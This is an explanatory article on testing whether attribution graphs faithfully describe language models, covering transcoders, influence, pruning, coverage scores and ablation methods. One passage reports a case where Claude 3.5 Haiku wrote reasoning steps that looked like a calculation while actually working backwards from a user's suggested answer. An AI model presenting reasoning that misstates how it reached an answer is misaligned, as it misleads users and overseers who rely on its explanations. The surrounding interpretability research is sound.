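# Testing whether attribution graphs are faithful to a model or only track the wording of its prompts

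## What an attribution graph shows and what a test must establish

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce one output on one prompt. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by analyzing their internal computations. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Later that year, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) described an open-source library that builds these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

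A standard example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and drew a graph of how it arrived at "Austin". In the graph, activity that stands for Dallas promotes activity that stands for Texas, and Texas together with "say a capital" promotes "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also report a shortcut that reaches Austin without going through Texas.

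A reader might doubt an attribution graph for two reasons. The model may not have worked the way the graph shows. Even if it did, a slightly different prompt may produce a different graph, and it is unclear whether the model worked differently or only the words changed. How the graph is built explains why these doubts are separate.

### Building the graph

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within each position. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The model uses the final sum to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

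The neurons of an MLP layer are poor units of explanation because most of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by using a second network, the transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input while keeping few units active at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the computation in two steps. The transcoder first computes z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) from the layer's input h, where z is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then computes W_dec z + b_dec, an estimate of the layer's output. Training penalises both error in the estimate and the amount of activity in z.

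Each entry of z is a feature. One direction in the model's activity switches it on, and it adds another direction to the layer's output. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as Texas, but the names are still guesses. Even for two-digit addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could check every case, they at first thought a feature stood for any sum ending in 5, when it stood only for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

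Anthropic's graphs use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Replacing every MLP layer with transcoder features gives a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. Small errors at one layer feed into the next and compound. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built from the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or completed with more than 80% confidence.

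To reproduce the original model's activity and outputs exactly on a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and the denominators that the normalisation layers use to rescale the activity. The local replacement model holds both constant. At every layer and position, it also adds back the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.

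That match is not evidence that the transcoder has captured anything. A transcoder that always returned zeros would also produce the match, because the added errors would then contain the whole MLP output.

The attribution graph is a map of this local model, with four types of node. A token node stands for a token of the prompt, a feature node for one feature active at one position, and an output node for a candidate next token. An error node stands for the reconstruction error at one layer and position. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can label them. The weight of an edge from a source s to a target t is

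a_s × w_s→t,

the activation of the source on this prompt times the linear weight between the two. If a Texas feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", the edge would weigh 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the activation function, so the graph divides that input among its sources without remainder. This works because transcoders take the place of the MLP layers' nonlinear steps and freezing removes the others. It also means that an edge can be heavier on one prompt than on another simply because the source feature is more active there.

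Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information attention moved from one position to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has only edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The interesting step, in which the model attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, happens in the attention pattern, so it has no node.

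Other methods try to fill that gap. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces what causes each attention head to attend where it does. Its circuit for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, contains a path that carries the notion of a state to the word "containing" and then matches "containing" with "Dallas". An ordinary attribution graph does not represent that matching. Neuronpedia, a public website for such graphs, now offers a version of the Dallas graph for the model Qwen3-1.7B that includes interpretable attention nodes, based on work by the group OpenMOSS.

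### Influence and pruning

A single edge misses whatever passes through intermediate nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues compute a score for the total. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, where the entry for target t and source s is the share of t's input that comes directly from s. A² then contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and the sum over every length is

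B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

with I the identity matrix. An entry of B is the influence of one node on another: the summed strength of all paths between them, where a path's strength is the product of its edges.

In a six-node example, the output takes 0.2 of its input from a feature F1, 0.6 from a feature F2 and 0.2 from an error node. F2 takes 0.75 of its input from F1 and 0.25 from another error node, and F1 takes all of its input from a token. F1's influence on the output is 0.65, the sum of its direct strength, 0.2, and its strength through F2, 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

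| Node | Direct share of the output's input | Through other nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| F1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Error node feeding F2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Measured by direct edges, F2 counts three times as much as F1, but F1 has slightly more influence. The unexplained share, which comes from error nodes, is also larger when measured by influence. It rises from 0.2 of the output's direct input to 0.35 of everything that reaches the output from the graph's starting points. The remaining 0.65 starts at the token and is the graph's replacement score.

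Taking absolute values discards the sign. If F1's direct edge pushed the output down while its path through F2 pushed it up, F1's influence would still be 0.65, but its net contribution would be only 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. A high score alone therefore doesn't show which way the output would move if the node were removed.

Which nodes and edges a reader sees also depends on influence. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, 80% by default. It then prunes the edges in a similar way, at 98%. For a prompt that calls for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report 236 nodes with the node threshold at 95%, 55 at the default of 80%, and 27 at 70%. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by each node's influence, that doesn't come from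 errors or pruned nodes. It falls from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58 across the same three thresholds.

They call their choice of threshold arbitrary, which is reasonable for a display setting, but the differently pruned graphs all describe the same run of the same model. This matters when comparing two prompts, because even at a fixed threshold, a feature can fall just above the cut on one prompt and just below it on the other. Pruning can also make a graph look like a more complete explanation than it is. In the six-node example, the token, F1 and F2 together hold 84% of the summed influence, so a cut at that point removes both error nodes.

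The remaining features are usually still too many to read, so researchers group related ones by hand into "supernodes". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports that the graph for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2 2B has 1,182 features at the paper's threshold. A human annotator's published version contains 21 of these, in five supernodes, and has a replacement score of 0.30. The paper's automatic grouping puts 458 features into eight supernodes and scores 0.53. The neat diagrams that circulate therefore show only a small part of the graph. They also cover only a selection of prompts, since Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

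### One prompt or a whole task

In earlier work on circuits, researchers instead picked a task, wrote many prompts for it, defined a measure of success, and searched for the attention heads and other components that success depended on. In one much-studied task, indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The resulting circuit is a subgraph of the model's components that is supposed to carry out the task in general.

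An attribution graph needs one prompt and no data set, as Hanna and colleagues point out, but it covers only that prompt. An August 2025 review by researchers at five organisations, with an opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes these graphs as "execution traces", meaning that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any x and y. A circuit found over many prompts averages over their phrasings, so a model that works differently on different phrasings can look uniform, whereas a graph for one prompt includes its phrasing as nodes.

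Both need checking, usually by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with another value to see what depends on it. To ablate a transcoder feature, Hanna and Ameisen set its entry in z to zero, which gives a new list z′, and add W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP layer's output while the model runs. Everything downstream can then respond, so ablation measures the feature's total effect, whereas an edge in the graph represents only a direct effect. In the six-node example, ablating F2 would remove 0.6 of the output's input, including the 0.45 that began at F1, and leave F1's direct 0.2 in place.

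### Does the graph describe the model?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model exactly, but this does not establish that it is faithful to the original model, because a replacement model can reach the same outputs by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away. They define mechanistic faithfulness as the extent to which the two models still agree when both are perturbed. For example, if suppressing the Texas features weakens "say Austin" in the local replacement model, it should also do so in the original.

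Shi and colleagues make a similar point about features in general. They grade claims on a scale that runs from a feature being present in the model's activity up to an explanation of what the network computes. To support a claim near the top, researchers must intervene on the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The claims drawn from an attribution graph are near the top of that scale, so the graph is a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the original model. The inventors of attribution graphs also describe them as hypotheses.

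### Does a difference between two graphs mean a different computation?

Even if two graphs have both passed such tests, the difference between them may come from the text. Each graph contains its own prompt's tokens, and many features respond to particular words or contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Two accurate graphs can therefore end in the same step without sharing any feature for it.

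A change of wording can also produce a prompt that the transcoder reconstructs poorly. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled letters and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. That graph would look very different from one for the same request in plain English, but much of the difference would reflect what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. It would be hard to tell what, if anything, the model had done differently.

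Similar graphs can also mislead, because a graph doesn't show why the model attends to a particular token. Two prompts can yield similar graphs even when the model picks out the relevant token in different ways. In a multiple-choice example from *Circuit Tracing*, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" token in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. A model that worked out the answer and a model that tends to choose "B" regardless of the question might produce nearly the same graph.

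So even if an intervention on each graph succeeds, we cannot draw a conclusion about the difference between the graphs without evidence of how much graphs vary when only the wording changes.

### A different sense of "faithful"

Faithfulness has another meaning in research on language models, and the two are easy to confuse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and chain-of-thought faithfulness is agreement between that written reasoning and the computation behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked on the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, after a user had suggested an answer. The written steps looked like a calculation, but in the graph the model got the intermediate number by working backwards from the user's suggestion. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026)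 extends this approach by tracing selected tokens of the written reasoning to obtain a compact graph for each sentence.

In both cases, the graph is used to judge whether the model's written reasoning is faithful. If the graph misdescribes the model, or if its oddities come from the prompt's phrasing, that judgment will reflect the error. Either the graph or the written reasoning can be faithful to the model when the other is not.

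### The Dallas prompt, reworded and swapped

Three prompts will serve to keep wording and computation apart:

- the original, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is";
- a rewording, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?";
- a swap, "the capital of the state containing Oakland is".

The rewording comes from *ADAG* (2026), which presents a system for describing attribution graphs automatically and includes this question in a set about state capitals. It asks for the same facts as the original, but it adds two words at the front, which moves every shared word two places later, and it ends in a question mark instead of "is". Because each feature node belongs to a position, a strict comparison would count the same Dallas feature in the two prompts as two different nodes.

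The swap changes only one of the eight words, but the model now has to retrieve that Oakland is in California and that California's capital is Sacramento. The rewording should change the graph more than the swap does if graph differences follow the text, and the swap should change it more if they follow the facts that the model uses.

Whether the swap changes "the computation" depends on the level at which the computation is described. Lindsey and colleagues drew the Oakland graph and found the same layout as for Dallas, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the same procedure on both prompts, finding the state and then its capital. The computation is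 the same at that level, but different if it is described as retrieving particular facts. At the level of single features at single positions, the rewording also counts as a change, as does nearly any other edit.

Rewording the prompt may also change the procedure. Claude has both a route through Texas and a shortcut, and the question form might rely more on one of them. *ADAG* gives some evidence that the two steps survive in the question form. Steering a cluster of units labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, with 93.4% of the probability, as one would expect if the state and its capital are separate steps. However, that result comes from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it cannot show that one model treats the two wordings alike.

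All of these levels are legitimate, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the graphs can count almost any pair of prompts as the same or as different. The researcher therefore has to state the claim before the test, and the claim has to be narrow enough to fail. "The model processes the two wordings differently" is too loose. "On both wordings, suppressing the Texas features makes 'Austin' less likely, and by a similar amount" is narrow enough because it specifies the features, the intervention and the expected result, so a different result would refute it.

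## Testing one graph by intervening on the model

Comparing outputs can't show whether the local replacement model is faithful, because its outputs match the original model's by construction. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a cross-layer transcoder that reproduced every MLP output in its training data could have learned a different function, and the difference would appear only on unfamiliar inputs. They also describe a case in which the causal structure may be wrong. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they built one graph from per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, and another from a cross-layer transcoder. The per-layer graph has a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other. In the cross-layer graph, the Copenhagen features are all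 in layer 1 and there is no mutual reinforcement. If the original model does rely on this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph reaches "Denmark" by a different route from the model's.

To find this kind of mismatch, researchers have to intervene on the model and observe the effects. It helps to know first how much of the computation the graph covers, because nobody can test a mechanism hidden in an error node.

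### Coverage: the replacement and completeness scores

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a way to train transcoders, defines the two scores that measure coverage. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens and passes only through non-error nodes. In the six-node example, it is 0.65.

Completeness is a local measure. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighting each share by the node's influence. In the six-node example, the average includes only nodes that have inputs, and the output has a weight of 1.

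| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Sum | 2.25 | | 1.9 |

Completeness is 1.9 / 2.25, or about 0.84. The token, F1 and F2 together account for the same share of the summed influence. The two values match because each node's inputs add up to 1, so both calculations divide the same total between errors and everything else.

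Completeness counts the explained part of each node's input, whereas the replacement score compounds the errors along a path. Suppose a token reaches the output through a chain of four features, and the output and each feature take a tenth of their input from an error node. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and it falls further as the chain gets longer. This probably explains much of the difference that Ameisen and colleagues found between per-layer and cross-layer graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via". Completeness was almost the same, at 0.78 for the per-layer graph and 0.80 for the cross-layer graph, but the replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61. Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths. For the Copenhagen analogy, the average path was 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

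Recent values for open models are somewhat higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The best of the four architectures compared in *Cross-Layer TopK* scores 0.62 and 0.90. These figures are for whole graphs and shouldn't be compared with the score of a hand-picked subgraph. According to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's version for subgraphs counts only what flows through the features someone has grouped, so anything left out of the subgraph lowers the score.

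A low replacement score is a useful warning, but a high one is less informative than it looks because it can be easy to get. Among the four architectures in *Cross-Layer TopK*, the one with the worst reconstruction error has the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to its keeping 452 features active per token, compared with 360 for the winner, so more of the influence can travel through features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the MLP's own neurons. With all the neurons included, the replacement score is a perfect 1.0 because no influence is left for error nodes to carry. This method requires no transcoder training, but the graph's units are hard to interpret.

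Both scores also come from a single run with no intervention on the model. A feature that supplies the right number on this prompt gets full credit, even if the model arrives at that number in some other way and would still produce it if the feature's supposed causes were removed.

### Carrying out an intervention

When Hanna and colleagues repeated the Texas-for-California swap on Gemma-2 2B, they had to choose which features to change, by how much, and in which layers. They changed all the features labelled Texas at the position of "Dallas", together with the California features from the Oakland graph. An intervention usually multiplies a feature's activation by a factor M, where M = 0 ablates the feature and a negative M reverses its effect. They used −4 for Texas and 10 for California. They restricted the change to layers 16 to 21, which is late enough for every altered feature to have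 an effect.

As predicted, "Sacramento" displaced "Austin". In the published chart, labelled "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Austin falls from 44% to 9% and Sacramento ranks first at 30%.

The choice of layers to intervene on can change the result. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so an intervention at one layer alters only part of what the feature does. Adding the feature's contribution at every layer while the model runs can count part of its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3.

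Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with what they call constrained patching. They record the model's activity on the prompt and compute a new MLP output for each layer ℓ in the chosen range,

y′_ℓ = y_ℓ + (M − 1) · a · d_ℓ,

where y_ℓ is the recorded output, a is the feature's activation and d_ℓ is the direction that the feature adds at that layer. They hold the MLP layers in the range to these values and let the later ones respond. Inside the range, nothing changes except what the experimenter put there.

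The six-node example shows how this affects a measurement. Suppose all edges are positive and someone ablates F1. If the range stops before F2's layer, F2 loses three quarters of its input, and the output should lose 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. If the range also covers the layers that F2 writes to, F2's contribution stays at its recorded value and the output loses only 0.2.

Even the 0.65 figure assumes that F2 weakens in proportion to its input. Features have activation thresholds, so losing three quarters of its input could turn F2 off completely, and the output would then fall by 0.8. Influence is therefore a better guide to which ablations matter most than to the size of each effect.

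On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and beyond. As a researcher suppresses "Analytics" over a longer range of layers, the effect should therefore level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range begins to cover the features that pass the effect on. Researchers can use this pattern to find where a feature acts. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and kept the one with the largest effect. That is reasonable for exploration but too lenient for a test, which should fix the range beforehand or report the results for every range tried.

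Iterative patching instead recomputes the features within the range as the change spreads, so knock-on effects show up there too. However, each recomputation passes through the transcoder, whose errors can cascade, so the result partly reflects the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching the better way to validate edges. The *circuit-tracer* library offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default, so two published interventions with the same description may have used different methods.

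### Which confirmations count

Some predictions from a graph are almost certain to hold. A target's input is the sum of its edges, so if an experimenter removes a source and keeps attention frozen, the target's input loses almost exactly the weight of the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues describe direct edges as "nearly forced" to pass this test, and the result is guaranteed when the patching range ends at the layer where the target reads its input.

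If a graph shows Dallas features exciting Texas features, which in turn excite "say Austin", then suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features simply because of how the graph's edges are calculated. The informative measurements are whether "say Austin" also weakens and whether the probability of "Austin" drops. Showing only that suppressing A reduced B mostly confirms that the edge between them was calculated correctly.

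It is also useful to predict what an intervention will leave mostly unchanged. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two parallel paths, one from the words about sport and one from the name. Ablating the features on either path had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the features on the other path, as the graph predicts. If the name had worked by activating the sport features, ablating the name features would have had a larger effect on them.

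The results for the sum 36 + 59 are more mixed. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit pathway collapsed while the size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. One would get 98 by keeping the tens digit of the correct answer, 95, and taking the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results are consistent with separate pathways but not with this explanation of the last digit, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into such numerology.

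### Steering harder than the model ever would

Ablating a feature, which means setting its activity to zero, often has too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the activity instead, and sometimes went much further. On the acronym prompt, reversing the single feature in the "say _A" group barely changed the answer, and they had to set it to −5 times its original value to see an effect. When they added a feature that was not active on a prompt, they often used values well above its typical range.

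They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only in part. Constrained patching has to stop at some layer, so it can't include everything a feature does. Many similar features also often share one role, so each contributes only part of the effect, and the others keep working when it is removed. Both explanations are plausible, and neither implies that the graph is wrong.

Strong steering weakens the evidence, though. Transcoder features can't have negative activations, so a factor of −5 puts the model in a state that the feature would never produce. If the answer then changes, the cause could be the proposed mechanism or general damage to the model.

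An experiment on image generation shows how easily the two can look alike. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. The model tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red at −80 times its activation, along with three companion features that they chose by different rules. They used eight prompts with 30 random starting points each. An annotator who did not know which condition each image came from labelled the images.

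| How they chose the companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companions | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Contrast removed the red most often of the four rules, but it wrecked three quarters of the images. The features picked from the graph did better. But features that merely tended to be active alongside the red one produced the requested colour almost as often, and the difference of 5.4 points was not statistically significant. The graph's advantage was that its features did less damage. So a successful intervention on features from a graph does not show that the graph's edges were needed to find them. Comparison with random features is a weaker test, and Eidt and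 Feldhus (2026) report in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* that traced features pass it in the language model OLMo-2.

### How often the predictions hold

Successful case studies give little evidence about unpublished graphs, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests in March 2025 that don't depend on how anyone interprets a feature.

One experiment tested whether a node's influence predicts its effect on the output. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature by constrained patching and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than the feature's activation. This supports using influence for pruning and means that a strongly active feature is not necessarily important.

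The researchers also tested pairs of features. They again ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, this time always from the feature's own layer to two layers above. They compared the relative change in each downstream feature with the influence between the two features. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

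That is a good result for an automatic method, but 0.72 probably overstates somewhat how faithful the graphs are. The pairs include direct edges, where agreement is almost guaranteed. The comparison also ignores sign, so if the graph shows one feature promoting another that it actually suppresses, the pair would still count as a success. On the other hand, some of the disagreement may come from the model compensating for the ablation. Features that were inactive on the prompt can become active after an ablation and reduce its effect, and an ordinary attribution graph has no nodes for them.

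The broadest test compared the local replacement model with the original model directly, rather than checking the graph's individual claims. The researchers disturbed both models in the same way at a single token position and compared the resulting changes in activity at every later layer. One layer after the disturbance, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 point about 37 degrees apart and have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The results are therefore consistent with a replacement model that gets the size of the response about right and its direction roughly right.

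The discrepancies compound over further layers. The direction of the response drifts gradually, while its size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. In the original model, normalisation rescales the activity as a disturbance grows, but in the local replacement model the denominators keep the values they had on the undisturbed prompt.

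Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they have better coverage scores. Better coverage can therefore come with a loss of mechanistic faithfulness, which someone choosing between transcoders on replacement and completeness alone would not notice.

The decay seems to conflict with case studies in which interventions on early features changed the answer as expected. Much of the explanation must be that the case studies use a weaker test. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, check only for a rise or fall, and use the layers that give the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse and conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at that level. A claim about a long chain of features therefore needs to be checked at several points along the chain, because success over the first few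 layers does not carry over to the last.

### A test in the original model

Mazur and colleagues designed a version of the pairwise test that a researcher could run on almost any single graph. They rank the graph's feature nodes by their influence on other features and keep the top 30. They ablate each of these in turn, at its own position in the original model, and measure how much the input to each of the other 29 changes. They then compare the measured change with the influence in the graph for all 870 ordered pairs. They argue that ablating in the local replacement model would be pointless because the graph was extracted from that model and agrees with it by definition.

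They applied the test to 86 graphs. FLUX.1 processes image and text in separate streams, and the mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain a feature in the image stream and 0.55 for those that explain a feature in the text stream. Two other image generators, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, had means of 0.62 and 0.58 for image features. These numbers are not far below Anthropic's 0.72, which is encouraging given the different kind of model and the use of per-layer transcoders. But the 86 graphs came from the case studies, so they are not a random sample.

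The text graphs were worse than the image graphs at predicting interventions, even though their features covered much more of what they were meant to explain. Features accounted for 84% in the text graphs and only 46% in the image graphs, where error nodes accounted for another 30%. Mazur and colleagues trace the text graphs' lower correlation to weak and middling connections, where pairs with nearly the same predicted influence can differ tenfold in their actual effect. Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the strongest pairs, was about the same for both kinds of graph, at 0.77 for image and 0.74 for text. A reader can therefore trust a graph's few strongest connections more than its ranking of the rest.

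Individual graphs also varied widely, from 0.32 to 0.90, so an average over other people's graphs is poor evidence about a particular one. Testing that graph directly takes only 30 ablations.

The same paper contains a rare case where an intervention supports a difference between graphs. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 features at each of the four steps in which the model turns noise into an image. Sources in the text stream carried 90% of the attribution at the first step and 5% at the last. If that reflects a change in the computation, suppressing text features should matter only early on. On prompts that asked for a cat, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the animal from 72% of the images. Suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none of 36 images. The prompt is the same at every step, so wording can't explain the difference. Earlier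 research that didn't use circuits had already found that these models rely on the text mainly at the start, so the experiment is more a successful check on the graphs than a discovery.

### What frozen attention leaves untested

Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns both when they built their graphs and when they intervened on the model, so the interventions can't reveal effects that the graphs miss for this reason. If a feature works by changing where the model attends, the graph has no edge for that effect, and an intervention with frozen attention won't produce it. The feature will seem not to matter in both the graph and the test.

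In the graph for the acronym prompt, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suppose that it mainly affects the attention patterns, perhaps because the prompt has already supplied the N. Suppressing "National" with attention frozen would appear to confirm that the word is irrelevant, but letting attention respond might show that it matters.

This suggests running an important intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free. If the results agree, freezing attention left little out of the graph for that prompt. If they differ a lot, the difference measures how much of the effect travels through attention, though it doesn't show the route. Mazur and colleagues ran their pairwise ablations in an otherwise unmodified model, where attention could respond. Their test was harder to pass in this respect than Anthropic's, which may explain part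 of the difference in scores.

A graph can show the route only if it includes the causes of attention. The score that determines how strongly one position attends to another is a dot product of two vectors, one computed at each position. If each vector is a sum of feature contributions, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Ameisen and colleagues proposed this decomposition as future work and warned of two difficulties. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so 200 features at each position would give 40,000 pairs for a single attention head. Several heads may also perform the same function together, and then an explanation of any one of them is misleading by itself.

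Work of this kind followed within months. Hanna and colleagues cite a 2025 method that adds sparse dictionaries for attention layers or the residual stream. The 2026 circuits by Franco, Rohr and colleagues, which match "containing" with "Dallas", address the same gap.

Such graphs yield new predictions that can fail. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, if the model attends to "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", then suppressing the relevant features at either occurrence should reduce attention to "Sally" and make "Sally" a less likely completion. The second prediction is the one worth testing, because the attention score is a sum and suppressing the features removes some of its terms, so a drop in the score is again almost guaranteed.

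## Scoring a subgraph: what replaces the removed parts, and how the score is normalised

To test whether the parts in a proposed circuit are enough to produce the answer, researchers keep those parts, ablate everything else, and compare the output with the full model's. If they are enough, the output should barely change. Intervening on one feature can show that the model uses it, but not that the whole circuit is sufficient. In most published work the parts are attention heads and MLP layers, but the test works for any subgraph, including the features of a pruned attribution graph.

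Researchers usually pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the information needed to do the task. For indirect object identification, the clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the corrupted one "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in the second prompt, so it has no right answer. Researchers then run the model on the clean prompt, but give every part outside the circuit the value it had on the corrupted prompt.

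The reverse procedure runs the corrupted prompt and restores clean values inside the circuit. This test is easier to pass because the restored information can leave the circuit and travel through the rest of the model, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Another variant removes the circuit and keeps everything else, to test whether the model needs the circuit. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran this variant on circuits from several search methods. The remainder scored low every time, even when the circuit itself was poor, so a low score for the remainder is weak evidence that the circuit is the right one.

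### What to put in place of the removed parts

Zero is the simplest replacement value. It is also a natural one for a transcoder feature, since most features are inactive on most tokens, but it has no special meaning for an attention head or an MLP layer. A head may write much the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that vector, so setting the head's output to zero can put the model in a state it never otherwise enters.

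Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over a set of prompts, which removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt, often the corrupted one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer resample ablation in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because each component only takes a value it would really have on some input.

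With resampling, however, the choice of the other prompt largely determines what behaviour the circuit has to account for. In the earlier Dallas example, if the removed parts take their values from the Oakland prompt, the circuit has to contain whatever leads to Texas instead of California. It doesn't have to contain "say a capital", because both prompts ask for a capital and the removed parts still supply that information. If the removed parts were set to zero instead, the circuit would need that step too.

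The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Wu and Barez corrupt a prompt by replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeping the options unchanged, so the circuit has to connect the question to the options. Some corrupted prompts in the MIB benchmark instead change the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that circuits found with these relabelled prompts mostly match labels and contain little of the reasoning about the question.

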